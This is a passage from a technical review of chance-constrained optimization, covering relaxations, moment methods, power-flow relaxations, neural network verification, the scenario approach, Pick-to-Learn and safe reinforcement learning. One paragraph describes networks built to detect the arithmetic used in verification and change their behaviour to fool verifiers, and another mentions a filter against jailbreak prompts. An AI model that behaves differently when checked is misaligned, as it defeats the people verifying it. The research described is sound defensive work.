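Like any outer relaxation, this one gives a lower bound on the cost. In the example, the relaxation with M = 20 proves that every acceptable margin is at least 9.0 cm. CVaR gives a safe margin of 20.6 cm, so the best margin lies between the two. The ceiling of 7.99 cents in Nemirovski and Shapiro's portfolio experiment likewise bounded the optimum.

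Exact solvers also rely on such bounds. A branch-and-bound solver fixes some markers at 0 or 1, relaxes the rest and computes the relaxed cost. If this exceeds the cost of a known acceptable decision, the solver can discard every combination in that branch. The relaxation does not weaken the safety guarantee here because the solver only returns decisions whose markers are all 0 or 1.

The relaxed decision may violate the original constraints. Before deployment, it needs a proof that the relaxation is exact for this problem, a rounding step followed by a check, or extra constraints that make the result an inner approximation.

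### Rounding and checking

Rounding can come with a proven bound on the violation probability. In a covering problem, such as buying enough capacity to meet demand, scaling a decision up can only help meet the constraints. The same is true of the robot's margin. Setting the constant M for each error towards the zone to the error itself turns the condition into m ≥ (1 − bₖ)ξₖ and gives a relaxed margin of about 9.7 cm. Doubling that margin covers every error whose marker is at most one half. Because the markers average at most ε, no more than a 2ε share of them can exceed one half, so the doubled margin has a violation probability of at most 10% on the list. It is also at most twice the best margin.

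Here, the doubled margin of 19.5 cm leaves about 3% of errors uncovered. The proof alone guarantees only 10%, so an engineer who needs a proven 5% should start from a relaxation with ε = 2.5%. Weijun Xie and Shabbir Ahmed prove bounds of this type for covering problems in *Bicriteria Approximation of Chance-Constrained Covering Problems*. Their result is compatible with the hardness theorem that Geng and Xie report, because it loosens both the violation bound and the cost.

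Another approach is to minimize the average violation and then count. Jiang and Xie (2020), in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+*, analyze a method that Ahmed, Luedtke, Song and Xie proposed as a heuristic in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Choose a budget for the cost.
2. Among all decisions within the budget, find the one with the smallest average violation, E[max(0, f)].
3. Compute the violation probability of that decision. If it is at most ε, lower the budget. Otherwise, raise it.
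4. Repeat, halving the range of possible budgets each time.

The second step is convex under the usual assumptions and uses the same average that the big-M relaxation limits. But the third step tests the original constraint, so any decision ALSO-X returns satisfies the chance constraint for the distribution used. In the robot example, ALSO-X finds the exact margin of 16.4 cm.

Jiang and Xie prove that ALSO-X always does at least as well as CVaR if the limits are convex in the decision and the set of allowed decisions is convex. The result can fail if some decisions must be whole numbers, such as how many generators to switch on. In the original tests, ALSO-X came within 4% of the optimum on every instance, but in extreme cases it may find no solution even when one exists. An extended version, ALSO-X+, repeatedly sets aside the ε share of outcomes with the largest violations and minimizes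 the average over the rest.

The advantage over CVaR extends to ambiguity sets in which every outcome may move by at most a fixed distance, but not to the Wasserstein balls in the previous section, which limit the average distance.

The count in step 3 is exact for a list. For a continuous distribution, it usually requires simulation, and the guarantee then needs a β. Ovalle and colleagues also describe keeping the markers fractional and adding complementarity constraints that force them towards 0 or 1. This avoids the combinatorial search but makes the problem non-convex and often requires solving a sequence of nonlinear problems.

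If a relaxation's error has a proven bound, the original guarantee can also be restored by tightening the risk level. For example, if every relaxed solution has a violation probability of at most 2ε, solving the relaxation with ε/2 in place of ε lowers that limit to ε, which gives an inner approximation. Lubin and colleagues developed an outer approximation of the two-sided power-line constraint with a provably small error, so it is a candidate for this adjustment.

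### Moment relaxations

When the limits are polynomials, researchers can build a sequence of relaxations that approaches the exact problem. In *Semidefinite Programming For Chance Constrained Optimization Over Semialgebraic Sets*, Jasour, Aybat and Lagoa (2014) look for the decision with the highest probability of meeting all limits. They first replace the decision with a probability distribution over decisions. This makes the problem linear without changing its optimal value, but a distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom.

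They then describe each distribution by its moments, the averages of powers and products of the variables, up to some order. Certain matrices built from a distribution's moments have no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation keeps this condition for moments up to the chosen order and ignores higher ones. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over such matrices. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the solver may return numbers that are not the moments of any distribution.

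As the order grows, the optimal value of the relaxation falls towards the true maximum, but at any fixed order it is only an upper bound on the probability of success. To guarantee safety, an engineer needs a lower bound that shows success is, for example, at least 95% likely.

The gap can be wide. In a first example with one decision variable and one random variable, the lowest-order relaxation gave a value of 0.66, while simulation put the best achievable probability at 0.25. A second example had five decision variables and five random ones, and the best achievable probability was 0.75. The results with a standard interior-point solver were:

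| Order | Upper bound from the relaxation | Adjusted estimate | Simulated success probability of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The bound stayed vacuous at every order, although the decision was nearly optimal from order 2 on. A relaxation can therefore find a very good decision without providing useful evidence that it is safe. Order 3 took more than four hours, and higher orders did not finish within 24 hours.

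Convergence is slow partly because a smooth polynomial has to approximate the sudden jump between meeting the limits and breaking them. Jasour and colleagues therefore also computed an adjusted estimate based on a function without the jump. This estimate converges faster, but at order 3 it was below the simulated probability, so it does not bound the probability from either side.

#### Turning the outer approximation inside out

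Lasserre (2017), in *Representation of chance-constraints with strong asymptotic guarantees*, uses similar tools to approximate the set of acceptable decisions. A semidefinite program produces a polynomial h(x) that is at least the probability of success for every decision x. The approximate set consists of all decisions with h(x) ≥ 1 − ε. This is an outer relaxation, so it can include unacceptable decisions, but their volume shrinks to zero as the degree of h grows.

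In one of his examples, the decision is a single number and ε is 10%. The acceptable decisions form two intervals, and the positive one runs from 0.308 to 0.771. At order 10, the basic method gives an interval from 0.188 to 0.867. Extra constraints derived from Stokes' theorem, which relates an integral over a region to its boundary, narrow this to between 0.260 and 0.799. An optimizer that maximizes the decision would choose the upper end, where the violation probability is about 30% with the basic method and 15% with the extra constraints.

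The approximation was also least accurate at small ε, which matters most for safety. With the extra constraints, the relative error in the same example rose from 0.2% at ε = 70% to 5.5% at ε = 40% and 16% at ε = 10%.

The same method can produce inner approximations if it is applied to the event that the system breaks a limit, as Lasserre does. This gives a polynomial that is never smaller than the violation probability, so every decision for which the polynomial is below ε is safe, whatever the degree. A low degree may, however, exclude many safe decisions, or all of them. *Distributionally robust polynomial chance-constraints under mixture ambiguity sets* (2018) extends inner approximations of this type to ambiguous and joint chance constraints, and the volume of safe decisions they exclude again goes to zero as the degree increases.

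Both versions converge to the same set, but only the inner one is safe if the computation stops early, so an engineer cannot tell from convergence alone whether a result is safe. Lasserre describes the approach as computationally demanding and limited to small problems, so in practice the computation always stops early.

### Exactness in power grids

Sometimes the solution to a relaxed problem satisfies the conditions that the relaxation dropped. It is then optimal for the original problem too, and the solver can check this afterward. Power grids are the best-known engineering case.

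Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost. Alternating current makes it non-convex, because power depends on products of voltages. In *Convex Relaxations of Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Halilbasic and colleagues (2017) collect these products in a matrix W. A physically possible W comes from a single set of voltages, so it has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the rest, which leaves a semidefinite program.

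If the solver returns a matrix of rank one, the relaxation was exact. A matrix with only two non-zero eigenvalues is also acceptable, because a known procedure converts it into a rank-one solution. In practice, no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the team requires the second largest to be about 100,000 times the third largest.

The plain relaxation failed this test, so they added a penalty on power losses. On a 24-node test grid, one version of the method passed with a penalty weight of 175 but failed again above 375. The penalty changes the objective, so the solution may no longer be the cheapest. The relaxation without the penalty limits how much more expensive it can be, because its cost is a lower bound on the true optimum. That lower bound was 99.74% of the penalized solution's cost, so the penalized solution is at most 0.26% more expensive than the optimum. On a 118-node grid, the lower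 bound was at least 99.99% of the penalized solution's cost.

These percentages measure cost, not the probability of a violation. To limit that probability, the method must account separately for errors in wind forecasts, and Venzke and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. The first requires the limits to hold throughout a rectangle of forecast errors that contains at least 95% of the probability, with β = 0.1%. They built the rectangle from 314 forecast scenarios. (Their formula for this number has 1 − ε where ε is needed to get 314. As printed, it gives only 17.) The second assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

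They tested both on the larger grid with 10,000 simulated scenarios for each of five hours and a tolerance of 5%. The table gives the highest violation probability in any of the five hours.

| Method | Voltage limits | Line limits | Generator limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for forecast errors | 4.3% | 46.5% | 48.8% |
| Linear model of the grid, with error intervals | 100% | 2.8% | 38.6% |
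| Relaxation with rectangle | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relaxation with normal errors, realistic forecast data | 7.6% | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| Relaxation with normal errors, simulated normal data | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

The last two rows show that the error distribution caused the excess violations, rather than the relaxation. The same decisions kept violations within 5% when the simulated errors were normal. The linear model is neither an inner nor an outer approximation. It ignores losses and voltage limits, and its solutions violated a voltage limit in every simulated case.

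The proof has two gaps. First, the rank test covers only the forecast and the extreme points of the error set. The method interpolates between these points, so the evidence for intermediate errors comes from the simulations. Second, the normal version allows each scalar limit its own 5% chance of violation. This is a looser requirement than keeping all the limits together with 95% probability, although Venzke and colleagues call it conservative. The table reports the three kinds of limit separately, so it does not show how often at least one of them was violated.

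Safety raised generation costs modestly compared with ignoring forecast errors, by 0.7% to 1.6% with the rectangle and about 0.5% with the normal version.

### Relaxing the attacker's problem

Neural network verification routinely uses outer relaxations and keeps its guarantees. A verifier tries to prove that no small change to an input, such as slightly altered pixels, can push the network's output past a limit. The exact problem is to maximize the output over all allowed changes, which is hard because the network has nonlinear units. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input a if a is positive and zero otherwise.

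Suppose the verifier has bounded a ReLU's input a between −1 and 1. The usual relaxation replaces the ReLU's exact graph, a bent line, with the triangle above the bend, so the output y can be anything that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ a and y ≤ (a + 1)/2. This makes the attacker's problem linear, but it also lets the attacker choose values of y that the real network could not produce from the same a.

For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 0.5), which has a true maximum of 0.5. In the relaxed problem, the attacker can choose a = 0.5, set the first unit to 0.75 and the second to 0, and reach 0.75. The verifier correctly certifies the network if the limit is 0.8, but if the limit is 0.6, it cannot prove the network safe even though it is. The relaxation can prevent the verifier from certifying a safe network, but it cannot cause the verifier to certify an unsafe one.

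In general, a relaxation keeps the guarantee if it enlarges the set of harms a decision has to withstand, and loses it if it enlarges the set of decisions that count as acceptable. Fractional markers enlarge the set of acceptable decisions, because they let the designer's optimizer treat a violated outcome as a twentieth of a violation. The triangle relaxation enlarges the set of harms, and the guarantee holds even if the designer trains the network specifically to pass the verifier, because every network that passes is safe.

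A certificate of this type holds for every disturbance in a given set. It becomes a probabilistic guarantee if the actual disturbance falls in that set with probability at least 1 − ε. The rectangle of forecast errors works this way.

### When rounding errors break the proof

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. The order of operations can therefore change the result, since (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 and (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

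Verifiers can account for rounding by computing an interval that is certain to contain the exact result. When the numbers are added in the second order, this interval contains only 1. If the deployed network adds them in the first order, it outputs 0, which lies outside the interval. The bound is therefore correct for the ideal network but not for the deployed one.

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that this gap can be exploited. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. In a network not designed as an attack, rounding matters mainly when the certified output is very close to the limit, and requiring a small extra margin helps. A network from an untrusted source needs verification for the exact hardware and software that will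 run it, which is much harder.

In the moment method, the true maximum of the semidefinite relaxation is an upper bound, but a solver that stops early may return a smaller value, which may not be one. In the five-variable example of Jasour and colleagues, a faster approximate solver returned 0.96 at order 3, where the interior-point solver returned 1.

Rounding can bring back fractional markers even in the exact big-M problem. Solvers commonly accept a marker as a whole number if it is within about 10⁻⁵ of an integer. With M = 100,000, a marker of 10⁻⁵ counts as zero but permits a violation of one unit. The solver can then report that no outcome breaks the limit when all of them do. A smaller M reduces the danger. The engineer can also detect the error with little computation by evaluating f at the final decision and counting the violations without the markers.

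## Replacing the distribution by samples: the scenario approach

The big-M formulation treats a list of outcomes as the whole distribution, but the list is usually only a sample. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in 2005, uses such a sample to bound the violation probability without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The engineer draws N scenarios independently, imposes the limit f(x, ξₖ) ≤ 0 for each, and solves the problem. If f is convex in the decision x, the problem stays convex and needs no binary markers.

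Setting the robot's margin to the largest error in its log is the simplest case, with one decision variable.

### Why only a few scenarios matter

A support scenario is one whose removal changes the solution. The robot's margin has one support scenario, which is the largest error. A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support scenarios, however many scenarios the engineer imposes.

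The proof uses Helly's theorem: if finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space have no point in common, then some d + 1 of them have no point in common. Take the set of decisions that each scenario allows, and add the set of all better decisions, meaning those with a lower objective value than the optimum. These sets have no common point, because no better decision satisfies every scenario. So some d + 1 of them have no common point, and the set of better decisions must be one of these, since the optimum lies in all the others. That leaves at most d scenarios, which are enough to rule out every better decision. If the optimum is unique, removing any other scenario does not change it.

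The step from here to a probability is a matter of counting. Pick any group of d scenarios and solve the problem with those alone. The other N − d scenarios had no influence on the result, so if its violation probability exceeds ε, they all satisfy it with probability less than (1 − ε)^(N−d). The full solution comes from one of the possible groups, so multiplying by the number of groups bounds β. Campi and Simone Garatti replaced this crude estimate in 2008 with a sharper one, which Geng and Xie reproduce:

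β ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. The right side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With d = 1 the sum is (1 − ε)^N, which gives the 37% calculated at the start for 100 errors and ε = 1%. Two formulas in the review start the sum at i = 1, which would make β zero for the robot.

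The bound is exact for problems that always have d support scenarios. For these problems, the violation probability follows a Beta distribution, as Berger and Jungers (2025) recall in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*. The mean of this distribution is d/(N + 1).

### How many scenarios a guarantee needs

A simpler rule is sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

The table compares it with the binomial bound for ε = 5% and β = one in a million.

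| Decision variables d | Simple rule | Binomial bound | Mean violation probability with the smaller N, if there are always d support scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 593 | 270 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 953 | 643 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 40,553 | About 23,000 | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | About 40 million | About 20 million | 5.0% |

The required number of scenarios grows slowly as β shrinks, because β enters through a logarithm. Lowering β from one in a million to one in a trillion adds about 550 scenarios to the simple rule at any d. The requirement grows faster with the number of decision variables, since each one adds 40 scenarios.

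If training sets every weight in a neural network, d is the number of weights. A network with a million weights would need 20 to 40 million independent scenarios and would have to satisfy all of them. If there are fewer scenarios than weights, the binomial sum equals 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if the network makes no errors on the scenarios. More data would not make the theorem apply, because training a network is not a convex problem. However, d counts only the parameters chosen using the scenarios. If an engineer freezes a trained network and uses new scenarios to set a single safety threshold, d = 1 and 270 scenarios are enough.

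Small tolerances also require many scenarios. Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2024), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, give the example of ultra-reliable 5G communication, where the failure probability may be no larger than 10⁻⁵. With ten decision variables, the simple rule then requires 4.8 million scenarios. They reduce this number by sampling only from an event that contains every plausible violation. In a portfolio problem, the event is that the total loss reaches at least half the level it exceeds with probability ε. If the probability of a loss larger than s falls like 1/s², this event has a probability of about 4ε. The tolerance within the event is then one quarter, whatever the value of ε, and 191 scenarios satisfy the simple rule for ten assets. Sampling from the tail requires a model of it, however, because a log of real losses contains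 too few such events.

### Dependent data, inexact solvers and repeated tuning

Independence is the easiest condition to break without noticing. Suppose the robot's log holds 270 errors, but each error persists for ten steps. The log then contains only 27 independent errors, and the β for a 5% bound rises from one in a million to 0.95²⁷, or 25%.

Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, deal with this by thinning the data. Their controller predicts a system's behaviour by combining stretches of recorded data, and it uses its own past prediction errors as scenarios. If errors more than M steps apart are independent, keeping every (M + 1)-th error gives independent scenarios, but the recording must be M + 1 times as long for the same number of scenarios. They keep every third error for a nonlinear system of two water tanks.

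The experiments in the same work use far fewer scenarios than the simple rule requires. The controller for a simulated Boeing 747 has 961 free variables, so the rule requires 19,497 scenarios for ε = 10% and β = one in a million. The experiment uses 50, for which the theorem gives no bound. The water-tank experiment uses 20 instead of 3,797. When operating close to its limits, the aircraft still broke them at none of 200 time steps, compared with 82 under the standard controller. If the steps are roughly independent, this is strong evidence that the violation probability in that simulation is below 10%, but the evidence comes from the test rather than the theorem.

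Even with enough scenarios, the theorem would cover only errors drawn from the controller's stored buffer, so it would not cover a rare gust missing from that buffer. An adaptive version, which keeps replacing old errors with new ones, reduced the number of violations from 97 to 11, but it has no theorem because its error distribution changes over time.

Convexity limits the number of support scenarios to d, the number of decision variables, and without it there can be more. Suppose a robot must park as close as possible to a door, and each scenario is an obstacle that blocks one stretch of the corridor. The only decision is where to park, so d = 1. If 30 obstacles stand side by side from the door outwards, removing any one would let the robot park closer, so all 30 are support scenarios.

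The theorem also applies only to the optimum. Geng and Xie point out that other decisions satisfying all N scenarios may not have the same guarantee, so a solver that stops early may return a decision without it. *On the probabilistic feasibility of solutions in multi-agent optimization problems under uncertainty* (2020) gives bounds for every feasible decision in convex problems by counting the scenarios that shape the whole feasible region. This count can be much larger than the number of scenarios that determine the optimum. In two dimensions, the optimum usually sits at a corner formed by two scenarios, while the feasible region may have 20 sides.

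Re-tuning on the same scenarios also weakens the guarantee, as testing several tolerances did in the portfolio example. Choosing among ten versions of a problem with different cost weights can multiply β by ten, and planning for this adds only 92 scenarios to the simple rule at ε = 5%. But if the engineer adjusts the weights freely until the result looks right, there is no fixed number of versions to multiply by. She has in effect made the weights decision variables too, without solving for the exact optimum that the theorem requires.

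### When the decision changes the distribution

The scenarios must come from the distribution under which the decision will be used. This requirement fails when a policy influences which states occur, as nearly every policy in a sequential problem does.

Suppose a wider margin takes the robot onto rougher ground, and the standard deviation σ of its error is 8 cm plus a tenth of the margin. An engineer collects errors at zero margin, where σ is 8 cm, and correctly computes that a margin of 18.6 cm gives a 1% violation probability for those errors. At that margin σ is 9.9 cm, and the robot enters the zone 3.0% of the time. Redesigning with new data gives a margin of 22.9 cm and a violation probability of 1.3%. The next round lowers the probability to 1.1%, and with further rounds the margin settles at 24.3 cm. If σ were instead 8 cm plus half the margin, each redesign would raise the margin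 further, and no margin would meet the 1% limit.

Zhu and Han (2026) study this loop in *Performative Scenario Optimization*. They call a decision a performative solution if it is optimal under the distribution it causes. Their method draws scenarios under the current decision, solves the scenario problem, deploys the result and repeats. In each round, the scenario theorem's guarantee for the new decision holds only under the distribution the previous decision caused. They assume that the probability of meeting the limit changes by at most L per unit of change in the decision, so the true violation probability is at most ε plus L times the size of the latest change. An engineer who knows L can use a smaller ε to leave room for this change.

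The loop converges if the exact best response is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two starting decisions by at most a fixed factor below 1. In the robot example, the factor is 0.23 in the first case and 1.16 in the second, so only the first case meets this condition. Weaker feedback and a more strongly curved cost function lower the factor.

Imposing more scenarios moves the solution towards a decision that withstands every possible outcome. This weakens the convergence proof for the sampled version, which assumes that the scenario solution approaches the chance-constrained solution as the number of scenarios, N, grows. With normal errors, the largest of N sampled errors grows without limit as N increases, while the correct 1% margin stays at 2.33σ. Discarding a suitable share of the scenarios would avoid this problem.

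Zhu and Han's application is a linear filter that blocks jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a language model's safeguards. Attackers see the filter and change their prompts, and the filter learns from the new prompts. In the simulation, both the filter and the prompts converge. However, the attacker's objective as printed has the wrong sign, so it moves malicious prompts deeper into the region the filter blocks instead of helping them evade it.

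The distribution can also be wrong from the start. In *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) look for a set of states within which a controller can keep a system with unknown equations. They sample states uniformly and apply the scenario theorem. If the set fills a fifth of the state space and ε is 1%, the controller can keep the system inside for one more step from at least 95% of the set's volume. But a running system does not visit states uniformly, and it might spend most of its time in the other 5%. The paper acknowledges that the uniform distribution is only a reference, but proposes applying the guarantee again at every step. After the first step, the state is no longer drawn uniformly, so the theorem does not bound the risk of a longer run.

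### Counting the scenarios that mattered

A problem with many variables may have few support scenarios, and Campi and Garatti's 2016 wait-and-judge method makes use of this. The engineer first solves the problem, then counts the support scenarios and looks up the bound for that count. The number of variables no longer appears in the formula.

Later work extended the idea to non-convex problems. The complexity of a solution is the size of the smallest group of scenarios that produces the same solution by itself. The bound ε(k) for complexity k solves

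C(N, k)(1 − ε(k))^(N−k) = (β/N) Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε(k))^(m−k), summed over m from k to N − 1.

For 1,000 scenarios and β = one in a million, it gives these values:

| Complexity k | Bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 500 | 59% |

An engineer who knows in advance that a convex problem has ten variables gets 3.2% from the binomial sum, rather than the 3.8% that holds without this knowledge.

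Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give a short proof. They require a property called preference: if a group of scenarios determines the solution, removing scenarios outside the group does not change which group is selected. Let p(k, m) be the probability that, among m scenarios, one particular group of k determines the solution and the solution's violation probability exceeds ε(k). For the group to keep its role when another scenario arrives, the solution must satisfy that scenario, and the chance of this is below 1 − ε(k). So p(k, m) shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ε(k) with each new scenario. Combining this with the equation for ε(k) gives

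C(N, k) p(k, N) ≤ (β/N) Σ C(m, k) p(k, m), summed over m from k to N − 1.

Summing the left side over all k gives the probability that the bound fails. The right side sums to β/N times the sum of N probabilities, one for each m, so it is at most β.

They also show that preference alone cannot give a tighter bound, which would require more information about the problem, such as the number of variables in a convex program. To show this, they construct an example, with numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, in which the bound fails with a probability as close to β as one likes.

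#### What the count costs

For convex problems, support constraints are usually easy to count. A constraint is active if the solution lies exactly on its boundary. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) notes that every support constraint is active, though some active constraints may not be support constraints. In ordinary cases, counting active constraints instead can only make the bound more cautious.

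This shortcut fails for non-convex problems. In the parking example, the obstacle next to the door is far from the chosen space, but removing it changes the solution. The engineer may have to remove scenarios one at a time and solve the problem again after each removal. With 1,000 scenarios and one hour per solution, that takes about six weeks. The result is a group from which no more scenarios can be removed without changing the solution. That is enough for a valid bound, but finding the smallest such group is a hard combinatorial problem. According to Berger and Jungers, the computation required typically grows exponentially with N.

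They avoid the count when an engineer repeatedly solves similar problems, such as planning a path around moving obstacles. Their method records the violation probability of each past solution, fits a Beta distribution to the record and chooses the next N from it. They prove that N converges to the best value if the complexity is the same every time. Early choices of N rest on little data, and measuring the violation probability of each solution may require many extra samples.

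*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of non-convex problems in which counting the scenarios that determine the solution takes almost no computation. The constraints have the form g(x) ≤ b(ξ), where g does not depend on ξ, so the uncertainty only shifts the limits. For each limit, only the scenario with the smallest b matters. With q limits, at most q scenarios therefore determine the entire feasible region. The bound holds for every decision in that region, so the solver does not have to find the optimum, and some variables may be restricted to whole numbers.

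The application is deciding which power stations to switch on. If a schedule must meet demand in each of 24 hours, at most 24 scenarios matter, and 1,000 independent scenarios give a bound of at most 6.1% for β = one in a million. The bound can be loose, because a new scenario may shrink the feasible region without affecting the chosen schedule. In tests with real Spanish demand data, the loss compared with the general theory was limited.

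Computing the bound takes little computation, which also makes early stopping practical. The engineer adds scenarios in batches, computes the bound after each batch, and waits until it is low enough before solving the optimization problem. Because the data determine when she stops, β has to cover every check she might have made. If she plans 20 checks, she can use β/20 for each.

#### Conditions that replace convexity

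Garatti and Campi's general non-convex theory, published in 2025, replaces convexity with three conditions on the method that turns scenarios into a decision. Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025) state them in *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*. The order of the scenarios must not matter. Adding new scenarios must leave the decision unchanged if it already satisfies all of them, and must change it if it fails any of them.

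These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Peng and colleagues apply the theory to games in which one player minimizes a quantity that the other maximizes. For convex strategy sets, they show that an approximate solution remains valid when the new scenarios allow it. But the second condition requires the method to return the same solution, which it does only if it is designed to keep an old solution that is still valid. For nonconvex strategy sets, Peng and colleagues use an older, looser bound.

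Ordinary neural network training breaks the first two conditions. The order of the examples affects the final weights, and adding an example changes them slightly even if the network already handles it correctly.

### Pick-to-Learn

Pick-to-Learn is a procedure that makes any training method fit the theory by controlling which data it sees. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) adapt it to control problems in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*. The basic procedure has four steps:

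1. Start with an initial network and an empty training set.
2. Test the current network on all the data outside the training set.
3. If every one of these examples meets the requirement, stop. Otherwise, move the worst one into the training set.
4. Retrain on the training set and return to step 2.

The final network depends only on the k examples in the training set, and every other example meets the requirement. Adding or removing examples that the procedure never picked would not have changed its choices, so it has the preference property. The bound is ε(k) from the table above, where k is now the number of picks rather than the complexity. With 1,000 examples and ten picks, the network fails on new cases at most 3.8% of the time, again with β set to one in a million. The bound does not depend on the number of weights or require any special properties of the training method.

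Paccagnan and colleagues emphasize that Pick-to-Learn uses all the data for both training and certification. Setting aside 500 of the 1,000 examples and finding no failure among them would give a bound of 2.7%. Pick-to-Learn gives a tighter bound only with four picks or fewer, but it can choose its training examples from the whole data set. They also compare it with two older approaches. Bounds based on the complexity of a whole class of networks are often vacuous. PAC-Bayes bounds, in their original form, apply to a random choice among networks, while an engineer usually wants to certify a single network.

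The main drawback is repeated retraining. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes the procedure as retraining the model after every pick until no errors remain outside the training set. A task with 1,000 examples that takes 500 picks therefore needs 500 training runs and ends with a bound of 59%. Contradictory or mislabelled data make this worse, because the procedure has to pick almost every example that the network cannot otherwise get right. The guarantee covers only the network trained on the picked examples, so retraining it on the full data set, which might improve it, would leave it without a certificate.

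A control engineer can stop sooner by accepting errors up to a threshold. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses such a threshold and replaces the exact ranking of the examples with a calibrated estimate.

### Allowing some sampled violations

Enforcing the limit in every scenario is often too cautious. If errors are normal, the largest of 10,000 recorded errors is typically 3.8σ, far above the 2.33σ that a 1% tolerance requires. Sample average approximation lets a share s of the sampled scenarios break the limit, and the resulting problem can be solved using the big-M formulation.

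Setting s = ε gives no useful guarantee. With 1,000 errors and ε = 1%, the engineer may ignore the ten largest and set the margin to the eleventh. The true violation probability then exceeds 1% in 58% of cases. More data bring the margin closer to the correct value, but it is still too small about half of the time. This is more likely with more decision variables, because the optimizer selects decisions that happen to do well on the sample.

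A stricter share restores the guarantee. The sampling-and-discarding theorem, which Campi and Garatti published in 2011, allows the engineer to discard k scenarios and impose the rest if

C(k + d − 1, k) Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k + d − 1.

For the robot with 10,000 errors and ε = 1%, the choices look like this:

| Errors discarded | Typical margin, normal errors | β |
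|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.81σ | About 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 55 | 2.54σ | Below one in a million |
| 100 | 2.32σ | 53% |

Discarding 55 errors keeps the bound with high confidence and requires a margin only 9% larger than the exact solution's. The first factor in the formula lowers the number of scenarios that can be discarded when there are more variables, because it counts the ways an optimizer could exploit the choice of which to discard. With ten variables, 10,000 scenarios and ε = 5%, the engineer may discard about 290 scenarios, fewer than the 500 that make up 5% of the total.

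James Luedtke and Shabbir Ahmed proved a result in 2008 that covers every decision that passes the sampled test, so it does not need an exact solver. Geng and Xie give a version for limits that change at a bounded rate as the decision changes. It requires a sampled share s strictly below ε, a small safety margin γ in each limit, and

N ≥ 2/(ε − s)² × [ln(1/β) + d ln(2LD/γ) + ln(2/(ε − s))],

with the last two logarithms taken of values rounded up to whole numbers. L is the largest rate of change and D is the width of the set of allowed decisions. With ε = 5%, s = 2.5%, ten variables, LD/γ = 100 and β = one in a million, N is about 228,000, compared with 953 for the simple rule. The proof does not use convexity, so it could in principle cover a neural network. A million weights would take about 17 billion scenarios under the same settings, and L is hard to determine for a network.

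A share above ε instead gives a probable outer relaxation, and so a lower bound on the optimal cost with a known confidence.

#### Sampled CVaR

CVaR is an inner approximation, but its guarantee applies to the CVaR of the true distribution and can fail when CVaR is estimated from data. With 100 samples and ε = 1%, the sampled CVaR is just the largest error. As with the robot's log of 100 errors, this value lies below the true 99% quantile 37% of the time. The 1% bound then fails, even though the solver correctly reports that the CVaR constraint holds for the sample. The sampled value falls below the true CVaR even more often, in 68% of cases if errors are normal.

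A larger sample helps because the true CVaR margin is wider than necessary and can absorb some estimation error. The required size depends on the tail and on how many decisions the optimizer can choose from. Geng and Xie (2019) describe the exact requirement as unknown. An engineer with only 100 samples can still find a candidate using the sampled CVaR problem, which is convex and easy to solve, but must get the bound from the scenario theorem or from fresh data.

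## Safe reinforcement learning: constraining expected cost in place of failure probability

A robot that learns its policy by trial and error can use few of the methods described so far. Its policy is usually a neural network with thousands of weights or more, which makes the scenario bound vacuous. The distribution of its runs also changes whenever the policy does. Training improves the policy in small steps, each based on a gradient estimated from sampled runs. Researchers therefore prefer constraints whose gradients are easy to estimate, usually a limit on expected total cost.

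### Why expected cost is easier to learn from

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The gradient of the expected total cost with respect to the policy's parameters is

E[ Σ (cost from step t onwards) × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ], summed over the steps t.

The term ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. To lower the cost, training moves them in the opposite direction, with larger steps for actions that were followed by higher costs. Costs incurred before an action don't affect the size of its step. A critic, a learned estimate of future cost, can replace the noisy total from a single run.

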